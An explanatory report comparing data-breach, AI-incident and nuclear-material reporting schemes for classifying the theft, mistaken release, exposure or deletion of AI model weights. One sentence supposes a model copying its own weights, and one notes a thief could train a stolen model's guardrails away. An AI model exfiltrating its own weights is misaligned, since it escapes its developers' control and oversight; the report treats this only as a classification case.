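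The American categories are more detailed, but they can't be used to count deliberate breaches. Theft and hacking are deliberate, and loss is normally accidental, but unauthorised access or disclosure can be either. It covers both a nurse who reads a celebrity's file and a clerk who posts a letter to the wrong address. Anyone who wants the share of accidental breaches would have to read the individual cases or guess how to divide this category.

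VERIS classes misdelivery, loss and misconfiguration as errors, and Becker's Hospital Review reports that these were the most common errors in Verizon's healthcare data. The federal form would split them up, with misdelivery under unauthorised disclosure, a lost laptop under loss, and a misconfigured server perhaps under either unauthorised access or an IT incident. Analysts using the two systems could therefore agree on every fact about a hospital's breaches and still publish different figures for how many involved a mistake.

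Reporting duties also affect which cases analysts see. Insiders were involved in 19 percent of the 1,438 healthcare breaches in Verizon's 2026 data, but in only 5 percent of the 2,713 manufacturing breaches. Hospitals may have more trouble with misdirected records, but they also often have to report them, while a factory that sends a design to the wrong customer may have no duty to tell anyone. Verizon warns that differences in reporting requirements can influence comparisons between industries. A law that required AI developers to report thefts but not mistaken releases would distort the data in the same way.

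HIPAA is more helpful on Event C. It treats an impermissible disclosure as a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that someone compromised the data. One factor is whether anyone actually acquired or viewed the information. An organisation with poor logs would find that hard to rule out, so poor logs make a report more likely, whereas under Verizon's definition they make one less likely. A legislature worried about developers keeping incomplete logs could borrow HIPAA's presumption for weights, although this would also increase reports about folders that nobody had opened.

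### Does a harmless loss count as an AI incident?

VERIS and the privacy laws classify what happened to the data. AI incident databases usually define incidents in terms of harm, and their definitions differ on whether to include a loss of weights before anyone has misused the copied weights.

The AI Incident Database, a public archive that volunteers contribute to, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system "is implicated". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* contrasts this with an earlier definition by Sean McGregor, from when the database was being developed, which required AI systems to have caused, or very nearly caused, the harm. The theft of a model doesn't meet the earlier definition, because the model didn't cause the harm. Under the current one, an editor could accept the theft as harm to the developer's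 property, if being stolen is enough to implicate a system.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has a stricter test in its AI harm taxonomy. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) lists the test's four conditions: somebody who suffered the harm, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. Event A may meet the first three, but it fails the fourth because the intruder's behaviour caused the loss, not the model's. The mistaken release and the deletion fail for the same reason. A model that copied its own weights would come much closer to meeting the fourth condition.

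The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has a definition that could include theft, but only on a generous reading. It covers harm to property and breaches of intellectual property obligations, but the harm must result from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system, and stealing a file is none of these. AIAAIC, an independent repository of AI incidents and controversies, accepts events that could cause harm, and its definition explicitly mentions "loss". But the event must have become public, so a theft known only to the developer and the thief would not count.

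Event C is the most likely to be missing from all these collections. It may not even be a near miss, since nobody knows how close a stranger came to taking the weights. The AI Incident Database has a separate class of "issues" for potential or anticipated harm, which seems the best place for it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* treats the boundary between incidents and near misses as unsettled, and notes that AI, unlike mature high-risk industries, has no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses.

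### Which AI schemes record intention?

The causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, has the clearest field for intention. It classifies each risk by entity (human, AI or other), intentionality (intentional, unintentional or other) and timing (before deployment, after deployment or other). The MIT AI Incident Tracker applies the same fields to cases from the AI Incident Database.

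Under the MIT taxonomy, Event A would be human and intentional. Event B would be human and unintentional, because the category depends on whether the outcome was expected, and the employee did not expect to release the weights. The timing entry for Event A would depend on which copy the intruder took. It would be pre-deployment if the copy was a training checkpoint, and post-deployment if it came from a server that customers were already using.

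A single set of fields fits Event C poorly, because the exposure was probably unintentional and any download intentional. A coder has to decide which act caused the incident before choosing a value. The coder can choose "Other" when the intention is unclear, but that value does not distinguish missing evidence from two people having different intentions.

The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which the AI Incident Database also hosts, classifies technical causes of failure and marks each one as "known" or "potential". It is of little use for classifying a burglary, but applying the same distinction to intention would let a developer record a deliberate act as a possibility without claiming that it happened. The OECD's reporting framework lists intentional misuse and human error as possible causes, and lets a reporter say whether something was a direct cause or a contributing factor.

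Some security catalogues do not record whether a loss was intended because they cover only attacks. The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against computer networks. When the Center for Threat-Informed Defense matched VERIS to ATT&CK, it left out the error category because ATT&CK does not cover unintentional acts. MITRE ATLAS, which Krawczyk and colleagues describe as the counterpart for attacks on AI systems, also catalogues what adversaries do. An analyst could use it to describe how an intruder copied model weights, but it has no obvious entry for an employee who published them by mistake.

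The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) has a more direct category for the loss, "model theft", which its taxonomy lists under exfiltration beside model inversion, a way of recovering information about the training data from a model. But AVID mainly collects weaknesses, so a badly protected server could appear there regardless of who took the weights, or whether anyone did. AVID classifies problems by their effect and by the stage of the model's life they belong to, and neither set of categories covers what the person responsible meant to do.

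### Classifying by cause or by harm

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* divides AI incident taxonomies into two groups. The MIT causal taxonomy and Goals, Methods, and Failures classify why an incident happened. The CSET taxonomy and a second MIT taxonomy, which has seven domains and 24 subdomains, classify the harm that followed.

For lost weights, the two families differ most in how they classify Events A and B. Suppose one gang uses the stolen copy to commit fraud and another uses the published copy to commit the same fraud. Classified by harm, both are financial losses, but classified by cause, one is a theft and the other a mistake. A police force allocating its fraud investigators might reasonably prefer to classify by harm, but a developer deciding whether to spend money on network defences or on checks before publication needs to classify by cause.

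Before either fraud takes place, there is almost nothing to record in a classification by harm. A classification by cause can include the intruder and the employee, but it does not show whether an unauthorised copy exists, which is the most important fact for anyone trying to prevent the frauds. VERIS comes closer to recording this with its confidentiality attribute, more fully called confidentiality and possession, though for weights "possession" has to mean exclusive possession.

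A database can use more than one family of taxonomies. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* argues that several taxonomies can usefully coexist because people use them to answer different questions, although conflicting legal definitions cause friction because they determine people's obligations. This seems right in principle. A database could record the cause, the state of the weights and any harm in separate fields, and update each as the evidence changed.

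The AI Incident Database hosts the CSET, MIT, and Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomies, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Krawczyk and colleagues found that most reports contain only core information, such as a title, date, description, alleged deployer and harmed parties. The core fields do not include intention. A short compulsory field for it, with "undetermined" as one of the answers, would probably produce better statistics than a more sophisticated taxonomy that volunteers use occasionally.

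### Why nobody can simply count the lost weights

As of March 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,366 distinct incidents drawn from 5,499 reports, according to the MIT tracker. Its core fields do not distinguish losses of model weights from other incidents. A search for "leak" would also return leaked conversations and personal data, and could miss a case that a journalist had called an unauthorised release. Reading all 1,366 entries would still miss any theft of weights that the editors had not counted as an incident because it caused no harm.

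Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on AVID's website, with the reports dating from 2022, 2023 and 2025. Even if several of the reports concerned model theft, ten would be far too few to estimate how often it happens. Verizon's dataset of 22,000 breaches is large enough for statistics, but its industry summaries sort the compromised data into groups such as personal, internal, credentials and secrets. A stolen model could already be counted under "secrets" or "internal".

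## How do nuclear reporting schemes separate loss from theft?

The IAEA's count of lost nuclear and other radioactive material goes back to 1993, but there is no such count for model weights. The IAEA's incident database has a group for incidents of undetermined intent, and American nuclear rules usually require companies to report either a loss or a theft within an hour. Both practices could be useful for weights. Other parts of the nuclear system are harder to borrow because copying a file, unlike stealing uranium, leaves the original in place.

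### Safeguards, the database and licensing rules

IAEA safeguards, one of three nuclear systems that are easy to confuse, are checks on governments. Inspectors and accountants look for signs that a state has diverted nuclear material from civil uses to weapons.

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, which dates from 1995, covers material that leaves a country's regulatory control through crime or carelessness. Governments take part voluntarily, and according to the IAEA's *Guidelines for the ITDB States’ Points of Contact* (2023), those that join do not have to report anything. A government that reports an incident must still meet any separate duties under safeguards agreements or treaties on nuclear accidents. The IAEA moved the database out of its Department of Safeguards in 2003.

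National licensing rules apply to the power companies, hospitals, laboratories and factories that hold the material. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes the rules and receives the reports. These rules are the closest nuclear equivalent of California's SB 53 because they require a company to report its own losses to a government.

One theft could involve all three systems. If someone stole enriched uranium from an American laboratory, the laboratory would have to telephone the NRC. The US government could then choose to report the theft to the IAEA's database, and the uranium might also have to appear as a loss in US safeguards records.

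### What the IAEA's groups sort

The database began as a record of smuggling. In 2000 the participating states widened it to include other unauthorised activities, and by 2006 the IAEA was sorting incidents into three groups. Those groups did not show clearly which incidents were related to trafficking, partly because there was no agreed definition of trafficking. In 2015 the states defined it as the intentional, unauthorised movement or trade of the material, particularly with possible or proven criminal intent. The present groups are based on this definition. Nuclear Engineering International gives the number of incidents in each group up to the end of 2025.

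| Group | Connection with trafficking or malicious use | Incidents, 1993–2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Confirmed or likely | 359 | 8% |
| II | Undetermined | 1,120 | 24% |
| III | Absent or unlikely | 3,147 | 68% |
| All | | 4,626 | 100% |

A government also assigns each incident one of 14 types, such as theft, loss or misrouting, to describe what happened to the material. The group describes what somebody may have wanted to do with it. Under the IAEA guidelines, an incident is a "loss" only when investigators have ruled out deliberate removal, and it always belongs in Group III. "Missing" material has disappeared without evidence of theft, loss or misrouting, and it always belongs in Group II.

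A theft can go in any of the groups. Suppose a thief steals a van from a building site, and the van contains a gauge with a radioactive source. If the police establish that he only wanted the van, the theft belongs in Group III. If he tries to sell the source to someone who wants to hurt people with it, the theft belongs in Group I. If nobody finds him, the theft will probably stay in Group II.

An incident's group also depends on how much the government discloses. According to the data page for the IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)*, an incident goes into Group II when the government's form contains too little information to place it elsewhere. Investigators may not know the thief's purpose, or they may know it but prefer not to share it during a prosecution. The government can reclassify the incident later.

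Group II therefore contains two kinds of uncertainty. In some cases nobody knows whether anyone took the material, while in others somebody stole it for unknown reasons. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, breaks down the 22 Group II incidents in 2024 into 11 thefts, 8 cases of missing material and 3 of unauthorised possession.

A form for lost weights would need to distinguish a theft by an unknown kind of intruder from a loss that may not have been a theft. A developer might have clear evidence that an intruder copied a model (Event A) but not know whether the intruder was a spy, a blackmailer or a hobbyist. With the public storage folder (Event C), the developer would not know whether there had been an intruder. An "undetermined" box could cover both cases, but only if another field recorded whether the developer had confirmed a theft.

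### Why most thefts are outside Group I

The database contains 730 thefts, including attempts. Even if all 359 incidents in Group I were thefts, the other 371 thefts would be in the other two groups.

Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that investigators confirmed a link to trafficking in nearly 4 percent of thefts, which would be fewer than 30 cases. The total number of Group I incidents is probably much higher, because the group also includes smuggling, illegal sales and scams. JAEA counted 20 thefts in 2024, with 11 in Group II and 7 in Group III, leaving two for Group I.

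The 68 percent in Group III is therefore not the share of accidents, and the 8 percent in Group I is not the share of thefts, which make up about 16 percent of all incidents. Most thieves seem to have had ordinary motives. *Missing or Stolen?*, an article by Gredinger and Kancsar in the IAEA's magazine, suggests that devices containing radioactive sources attract thieves because they look valuable as scrap metal or for resale.

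This way of sorting incidents suits a database that exists mainly to fight nuclear smuggling, but it would be less suitable for weights. If someone steals a gauge for scrap metal, the danger may largely end when the police recover it. Somebody who copies weights out of curiosity can later sell them, publish them or lose them to a better-organised thief, while keeping a copy, so the thief's original purpose is a poor guide to what will happen to the weights. The database also records whether anyone has recovered the material. That field would be misleading for a file, since seizing one disk does not show that it held the only copy.

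These figures are better evidence of the mix of incidents than of whether nuclear theft is becoming more common, because the totals also change with how states report. Nuclear News notes in *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) that only 34 of the 145 participating states reported an incident in 2025. They reported 236 incidents, up from 147 in 2024, and the IAEA attributed the increase to late reports. Nuclear Engineering International attributes an earlier jump, in 2006 and 2007, to one state changing its reporting practices.

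### How the database handles uncertain and minor cases

The grouping affects who sees a report. According to the IAEA guidelines, Canada sends incidents from Groups I and II to a list of mostly police, intelligence and border officials. A smaller list receives all three groups, so that its members can also look for lessons in the accidents. Canadian police therefore hear about missing material before anyone has shown that it was stolen. A similar arrangement could work for Event C, where proof of a download might never be found.

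The guidelines also suggest telling police about some Group III losses in their own region, because a criminal could pick up the lost material. The same reasoning applies more strongly to an employee's mistaken publication of weights (Event B). This event resembles "misrouting", the IAEA's type for material sent to the wrong address by mistake, and would naturally belong in Group III. But anyone can download weights from a public link, including the people Group I is meant to catch.

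Each form has two parts. Part 1 contains basic facts, such as the date, place, group and type, and whether anyone has recovered the material. Part 2 contains a fuller account, and the government can restrict who sees it. AI regulators could use the same division to warn other developers about a theft without telling them, or anyone who broke into their email, which weakness the thief used.

Governments can report frequent, minor Group III incidents every three months on a simplified batch form. They cannot use it for thefts or for incidents involving nuclear material or radioactive sources above a certain strength. A batch form would have suited the minor permission errors that the July 2025 draft of SB 53 made reportable. A developer could have listed these errors quarterly and reported a suspected theft separately.

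The database's weak point is slow reporting. The IAEA encourages governments to report within 24 hours but admits that this "is rarely accomplished in practice". A government first has to gather the facts from police, regulators and companies, then decide what it can share. The IAEA does not intend the database as an alarm system and has a separate website for emergencies. A voluntary international database of lost weights would probably have the same delays.

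### One hour for a loss or a theft

American licensing rules require much faster reporting. The NRC's *Reports of loss or theft or attempted theft or unauthorized production* (1987) requires a company to notify the NRC within one hour of discovering any loss, theft or other unlawful diversion of its special nuclear material (plutonium and certain forms of uranium), or any attempted theft. The company does not have to determine first whether missing material was stolen or misplaced. The rule exempts inventory differences, which are gaps between measured and recorded amounts.

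The company can add the explanation later. The NRC's *Reports of theft or loss of licensed material* (1991), which covers a wider range of radioactive material, treats "lost, stolen, or missing" items together. It requires a written report within 30 days of the first telephone call, describing the circumstances of the loss, the material's actual or probable whereabouts, and the company's efforts to recover it. The company has another 30 days to report anything else of substance it learns.

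California's form for critical safety incidents includes a short description of what happened, but not the whereabouts of the weights or the steps taken to recover them. Updates are optional. For weights, a question about whereabouts would probably be the most valuable addition. The developer in Event A could state that an intruder had one copy and that nobody had yet found others, and would have to correct this if the model appeared on a file-sharing site.

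The NRC's security rules pay more attention to intent. The NRC's *Security Notifications, Reports, and Recordkeeping* (2023) sets several deadlines, of which these are the most relevant:

| What the company discovers | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An imminent or actual attack that makes it start a security response | 15 minutes |
| Reason to believe that someone has stolen nuclear material, or has tried or threatened to | 1 hour |
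| Loss of a shipment in Category I, the most sensitive class of material | 1 hour |
| Loss of a shipment in a lower category | 4 hours |
| An unauthorised person entering a protected area, or trying to | 4 hours |
| A weakness that could let someone in, without timely temporary protection | 8 hours |

"Reason to believe" is a low standard, which suits the first hour of an investigation. A broken lock and an empty shelf would probably meet it. The company therefore reports a suspected theft to the NRC before anyone has established intent, and can withdraw the report if, for example, the police later determine that nobody had a malevolent intent.

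For weights, a developer should be able to withdraw the word "theft" without withdrawing the whole report. The police might find that a researcher who took weights home for the weekend had no malevolent intent, but her copy would still exist.

Shipment deadlines are an exception to the equal treatment of loss and theft. A company has one hour to report a suspected theft from a Category II shipment, but four hours to report the shipment lost. The 1987 rule appears to require a call about the loss within one hour, although it also lets the company avoid reporting twice. It isn't clear which deadline applies, so a cautious company would call within the hour.

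### Reporting an open door

The nuclear rule closest to Event C is a safeguards rule, the NRC's *Special reports* (2018). It requires some American holders of nuclear material that are subject to IAEA safeguards to telephone the NRC immediately if they lose more than a specified amount. They must also call if containment changes unexpectedly "to the extent that unauthorized removal of nuclear material has become possible". A hole in a storeroom wall could therefore require a report even if all the material were still inside, whether a burglar or a careless builder had made it.

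An equivalent rule for weights would require a report when an unexpected change let unauthorised people copy them. The public folder clearly qualifies. The developer would have to report it even if the logs were too incomplete to show whether anyone copied the weights, because the rule requires only that they could have. Under Verizon's definition of a breach, incomplete logs can excuse the developer.

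The eight-hour rule for security weaknesses is a less suitable model. If a nuclear company puts temporary protection in place within the time its security plan allows, such as a guard beside a broken door, it only has to log the weakness within 24 hours instead of reporting it within eight. That is reasonable if the company can then check that nothing is missing from the room. A developer that closed the public folder ten minutes after finding it might claim the same exemption. But people could have downloaded the files during the previous nine days, and checking that the files were still there would not show whether anyone had copied them.

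The NRC has a separate rule for things that people can steal by copying. Its security rules refer companies to that rule for incidents involving the "deliberate disclosure, theft, loss, compromise, or possible compromise" of classified documents and information. This list fits weights better than most of the rules for uranium do. "Possible compromise" describes Event C accurately, without implying that somebody copied the weights or that nobody did.

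### The four events under nuclear rules

Nuclear rules do not apply to model weights, but the following table gives the closest equivalents, treating each model as if it were a highly sensitive piece of nuclear material.

| Event | IAEA type and group | American deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A. An intruder copies the weights | Theft, Group II until there is evidence of the purpose | 1 hour |
| B. An employee publishes the weights by mistake | Misrouting or loss, Group III | 1 hour, as a loss |
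| C. A folder with the weights stays public for nine days | No good match, because nothing has disappeared | Immediately, under the rule on containment |
| D. A deletion destroys the only copy | No good match, because nothing has left the developer's control | No clear equivalent |

The American rules handle the first three events better than the IAEA's groups do. They would require the developer to report Event B as quickly as Event A, much as SB 1047 would have done with its 72-hour deadline, and they would cover Event C without proof of copying. The nuclear comparison is less useful for Event D, because plutonium can't be deleted the way model weights can. Governments would need a separate rule if they wanted reports of models that no longer existed.

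Attempted theft is also harder to define for weights than for nuclear material. The NRC requires attempted thefts to be reported within an hour, but the weights clauses in SB 1047 and SB 53 do not mention attempts. People rarely try to steal plutonium, while a large AI developer may face fraudulent emails and automated scans every day. If it reported each one as an attempted theft of its weights, the reports would be nearly useless.

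The NRC requires companies to report suspicious activity, such as someone watching a plant, but gives them up to four hours to assess it and lets them leave out anything that appears innocent. AI legislators could similarly limit reports to attempts that got past at least one safeguard or were clearly aimed at the weights. Developers would then have to report an intruder who got into the storage server but failed to copy anything. The intruder's methods would be worth sharing because he might try them on another developer.

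### What would replace a gram of plutonium?

Under nuclear rules, the quantity of material determines which losses a company must report and how quickly. The 1987 rule applies to companies that possess at least one gram of plutonium or of certain uranium isotopes. Under the NRC's 1991 rule, a company must telephone immediately if at least 1,000 times a listed quantity is lost, stolen or missing and members of the public could receive a radiation dose. If the amount is more than ten times the listed quantity, the company has 30 days to report and only has to report what is still missing by then.

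Mass helps indicate how serious a loss of nuclear material is, but file size would not do the same for model weights. A large, outdated model may be less dangerous than a small new one, and half a weight file is not half as useful as the whole. Counting copies would not work either. More plutonium is more useful to a bomb-maker, but a second copy of the same model adds little for a thief who can make as many as he likes.

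The nearest substitute is capability, meaning what someone could do with the model. A regulator might require an immediate report for a model that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and allow longer for other models. California and New York already use training computation as a threshold, which is easier to measure than capability but only indirectly related to danger.

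Capability has two disadvantages as a threshold. First, it is harder to measure consistently than the mass of plutonium, because test results depend on how hard the testers try and what tools they give the model. Second, the importance of a given capability changes, so regulators would have to revise the threshold often. The theft of a closed model may be serious in March but minor in September if somebody has published an equally capable open-weight model in between.

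AI models would also need to be classified in advance. A nuclear company knows the category of its material before any theft occurs. A developer that had to run a month of tests after a theft could not realistically meet a one-hour or even a 72-hour deadline. It would be better to assign each model a provisional category during training, and to place untested models in the highest category that seems plausible.

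### Ortega's proposal for AI incidents

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) borrows from civil nuclear power. It suggests that a developer should write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model to the public. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. For example, the developer might claim that the model cannot help a novice carry out certain cyberattacks, and support this with an experiment comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't.

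An incident is then any event that weakens a claim in the case. The developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering one, and the agency could coordinate an emergency response. The agency could also investigate the cause, with access to the model and internal documents, and order all relevant developers to improve their safety and security procedures.

Ortega defends each part by comparison with American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. The nuclear precedents concern reactor events rather than stolen material. In 2024, a power company told the NRC that a plant's secondary containment, which helps to stop radiation from escaping after a meltdown, had not worked for eight hours. There was no sign that a meltdown was coming, but the company had to report that a layer of protection had failed. Laws that require reports only after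 injuries don't cover such warnings.

Ortega argues that these industries' incident rules are promising templates because accidents or attacks in each industry could kill thousands of people within months, and AI may soon pose comparable threats. This is a good argument for some compulsory reporting, but weaker evidence that the same procedures would work. Reactor operators can inspect and repair a faulty containment building, but a developer cannot inspect a copy of its weights on a stranger's computer. The government agency would also have trouble containing an incident if it didn't know where the copy was.

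The proposal concerns incidents caused by publicly deployed systems, so it does not directly cover lost weights, but it would be simple to extend. If the developer's case included the claim that unauthorised people could not obtain the weights, Events A, B and C would each weaken that case. The developer would have to report all three within 24 hours, even without proof of harm or intent. It would not have to report Event D, because nobody would have obtained anything.

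Without that claim, it is unclear whether a theft would count. In Ortega's example, a developer argues that its model is safe because its guardrails resist attempts to bypass them. A thief with the weights could train the guardrails away, making the stolen copy unsafe. The developer could reply that its argument covered only the version on its own servers, which was as safe as before.

Ortega acknowledges that developers would have an incentive to make as few claims as possible, because each one creates more events to report. One remedy in the paper is for the agency to review every case before release and require certain broad claims. Security of the weights could be one of them. The paper doesn't specify how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim, which would matter a good deal for a folder that was public for only nine minutes.

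The theft may also happen before there is a case for it to weaken. The developer writes its case before public release, but a thief may prefer to steal the model earlier, when no competitor has seen it. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write cases for models they use internally, and a rule for weights would have to include those models. Even then, the rule would have to begin during training to cover a stolen checkpoint.

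## Can weights be accounted for as nuclear material is?

A company can report only the losses it notices. Nuclear companies notice some losses through material accounting, which means measuring their stock at set intervals and comparing the result with their records. This comparison does not work for model weights, because someone can steal a complete copy and leave the developer with everything it had before. A developer can instead keep records of its copies, of who reads them, and of the data leaving its network. It can use those records to prove that a known copy moved, but not that nobody else has one.

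### The inventory difference

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100.0 kg of plutonium, receives 20.0 kg and ships 18.0 kg. According to its records, it should have 102.0 kg left. At the end of the year, staff measure the stock and find 101.2 kg. The gap is the inventory difference:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock = inventory difference

100.0 + 20.0 − 18.0 − 101.2 = 0.8 kg

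The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the same equation under the name "material unaccounted for". A negative result means staff found more material than the records listed.

Whether 0.8 kg is worrying depends on how accurately the plant can measure. Plutonium in a working plant may be in tanks, powders and scrap, and staff cannot weigh or sample any of it perfectly. If the errors are independent, accountants combine them by squaring each one, adding the squares and taking the square root. Say that the standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is 0.34 kg for each of the two stocktakings and 0.1 kg each for receipts and shipments:

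√(0.34² + 0.34² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.5 kg

This is about half a percent of the stock, which is the precision that the IAEA expects of plants making plutonium fuel.

Even if nothing is missing, the inventory difference will vary around zero from year to year. To limit false alarms to 5 percent, the plant sets its alarm threshold 1.645 standard deviations above zero, at about 0.82 kg. The measured difference of 0.8 kg is just below the threshold, so there is no alarm, but some plutonium could still be missing. If 1 kg had really gone, the measured difference would vary around 1 kg. It would exceed 0.82 kg about 64 percent of the time, and the plant would miss the loss the other 36 percent.

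A higher alarm wastes less of the investigators' time but misses more losses. The IAEA gives 1 percent as an example of a suitably small false-alarm rate, and mentions limits of two or three standard deviations. With the same 0.5 kg error, the choices look like this:

| Alarm set at | False alarms when nothing is missing | Chance of catching a 1 kg loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 kg | 5% | 64% |
| 1.16 kg | 1% | 37% |
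| 1.50 kg | 0.1% | 16% |

The plant can improve both columns at once only by measuring more accurately. Repeating a measurement reduces random errors, but it doesn't correct the error from a scale that always reads slightly low.

### How much is enough for a bomb

A 1 kg loss of plutonium would go undetected a third of the time, but the IAEA is mainly looking for larger losses. It defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that matters most for weapons. These figures differ from critical masses because they allow for material wasted during manufacture.

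The plant in the example would almost certainly detect a loss of 8 kg, which is 16 times its measurement error, but a larger plant might not. The IAEA expects a measurement error of about 1 percent at plants that extract plutonium from used fuel. If such a plant handled 800 kg between stocktakings, its standard deviation would be 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. An alarm with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would have a threshold of about 13 kg and would detect an 8 kg loss only about a quarter of the time.

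For this reason among others, the IAEA does not rely on accounting alone. Its inspectors also use seals, cameras and radiation monitors, and they take their own measurements instead of trusting the operator's. The agency also adds up inventory differences over several periods, since a loss too small to notice in one year may be visible after five.

### Two shortages, one explanation

An inventory difference large enough to raise an alarm still does not show what happened to the material. It may be stuck in a pipe, sitting in a badly measured waste drum, or stolen. Even when a loss is confirmed, the accounts do not show whether it was an accident or a theft, because the IAEA's reporting codes have a single entry, "other loss", for both. *General Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, exempts inventory differences from the one-hour reporting rule, which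 makes more sense given that many of them are only measurement errors.

The best-known unexplained shortage in the United States was discovered in 1965 at the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) in Apollo, Pennsylvania. The plant turned enriched uranium into reactor fuel and recovered uranium from scrap. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010), more than 200 pounds of weapons-grade uranium went missing. That is about 91 kg, or more than three significant quantities.

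Some people suspected the company of secretly sending the uranium to Israel for its nuclear weapons programme. Another explanation is that the plant gradually lost the uranium in its processes and waste. Government surveyors found no evidence of diversion at the time, but could not rule it out. They also had trouble measuring what was left, because nobody could take representative samples of some of the scrap. Any uranium the company later recovered from that scrap could have changed the size of the loss.

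In 1978 the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the affair in secret. The government declassified the review decades later, and the Federation of American Scientists concluded that it only highlighted the mystery. In the local newspaper report *Nuclear material doled out ‘like it was candy’ 50 years ago*, Thomas (2017) also found no hard evidence that the company had diverted the uranium, and suggested that digging up a nearby nuclear waste dump might be the only way to find out. A large amount of uranium in the dump would support the process-loss explanation, but finding little there would not prove that anyone stole the missing uranium.

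The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield in England had a larger shortage, but investigators traced it to a broken pipe. The pipe began leaking a solution of dissolved nuclear fuel, possibly in July 2004, and broke completely in January 2005. By the time the operator learned of the leak on 20 April 2005, 83,000 litres had escaped, containing 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, according to Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*. The plutonium alone amounted to 20 significant quantities.

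Accounting helped reveal the leak. World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence* says that calculations showed a discrepancy between what went into the plant and what came out. The US Department of Energy also reports signs of liquid in a sump, a drainage pit in the floor of a shielded, steel-lined cell. Managers then ordered a camera inspection and found the solution on the cell floor. The most likely cause, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*, was metal fatigue in the pipe from the swaying of a suspended tank.

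Both shortages appeared in the accounts as missing material. At Sellafield the material was still inside one sealed cell, so a camera could find it. At Apollo it could have been in the scrap, the waste, the ground or another country, and the accounts could not show which.

THORP also shows that accounting can be too slow to stop a thief. The calculations worked eventually, but about eight months passed before anyone noticed that enough plutonium for several bombs was in the wrong place, though still inside the building.

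### A theft that balances the books

Model weights are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect. The IAEA distinguishes loose material, which staff have to measure, from separate items such as fuel assemblies, which they can count. The inventory difference for items should be exactly zero, and any other figure points to a problem such as a bookkeeping mistake. Copies of a weight file are also items, so a developer can count them without measurement error and check every bit of each one.

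Suppose a developer starts the month with 12 copies of a model, makes three more and deletes two. It should have 13. If staff check the servers and find 13, the inventory difference is zero.

Suppose an intruder copied the weights during that month (Event A). The developer still has 13 copies, and the inventory difference is still zero. Counting terabytes instead of copies doesn't help, because the amount of data on the servers hasn't changed either. The only change is a new copy outside the developer's accounts.

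The results for the four events are almost the reverse of what a regulator would want.

| Event | Inventory difference | Where the developer might notice it |
|---|---|---|
| A. An intruder copies the weights | 0 | Access records, or unexplained outbound data |
| B. An employee publishes the weights by mistake | 0 | Access records, or the public file itself |
| C. A folder with the weights stays public for nine days | 0 | Records of the changed setting and of any downloads |
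| D. A deletion destroys the only copy | 1 | The stocktaking |

The method detects only the deletion, the one event in which no outsider gains anything. The developer would probably have noticed the deletion without any accounting, because its model would have stopped working.

A surplus would be more informative than a shortage. If staff expected 13 copies and found 14, the inventory difference would be −1. A small surplus at a nuclear plant is usually a measurement error, but for weights it would mean that somebody had made a copy without recording it, perhaps a researcher who needed one for an afternoon and forgot to delete it. The developer could then delete the copy before an intruder found it. However, a stocktaking can only find surplus copies in places staff can search, which do not include a thief's computer.

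### Keeping a register of copies

Staff can only recognise a surplus if they know how many copies there should be. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) asks companies to achieve "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters" by keeping a secure internal register of every device and location that holds the weights. It also asks them to control access to those devices and set up alerts for copying to devices that the company does not manage.

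The requirement covers "unreleased" weights, which is sensible, because nobody could keep a register of everyone who has downloaded Kimi K3. It also applies to few companies, since the European Commission describes the safety and security chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models.

RAND recommends similar measures in a list of security controls for model weights. They include keeping a central inventory of "production" models, which might leave out training checkpoints, and storing weights on secure servers instead of local devices. The storage rule makes a forgotten copy on a researcher's laptop less likely. But RAND also recommends regular backups, and each backup is one more copy to protect. A training run that saved a checkpoint every hour for 90 days would produce 2,160 checkpoints, so software would have to keep the register.

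Each entry could be modelled on the records required by the American Code of Federal Regulations, under which companies generally have to record the receipt, location, unique identity, transfer and disposal of their nuclear material. When one company sends material to another, the sender must report the transfer by the end of the next working day and the recipient must report it within ten days. AI developers and their business partners could do the same when a developer shares a copy of its weights. If the partner never confirmed receiving the copy, the developer would know to investigate.

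"Unique identity" is harder to establish for weights because copies of a weight file are identical, whereas each drum of uranium can have its own serial number. Files are usually identified by a hash, a short value calculated from their contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing even one bit changes it. RAND recommends hashes mainly for detecting tampering, but they could also show that a file on a sharing site was an exact copy of the developer's model. They could not show which of the 13 copies it came from, and would not match partial or derived copies.

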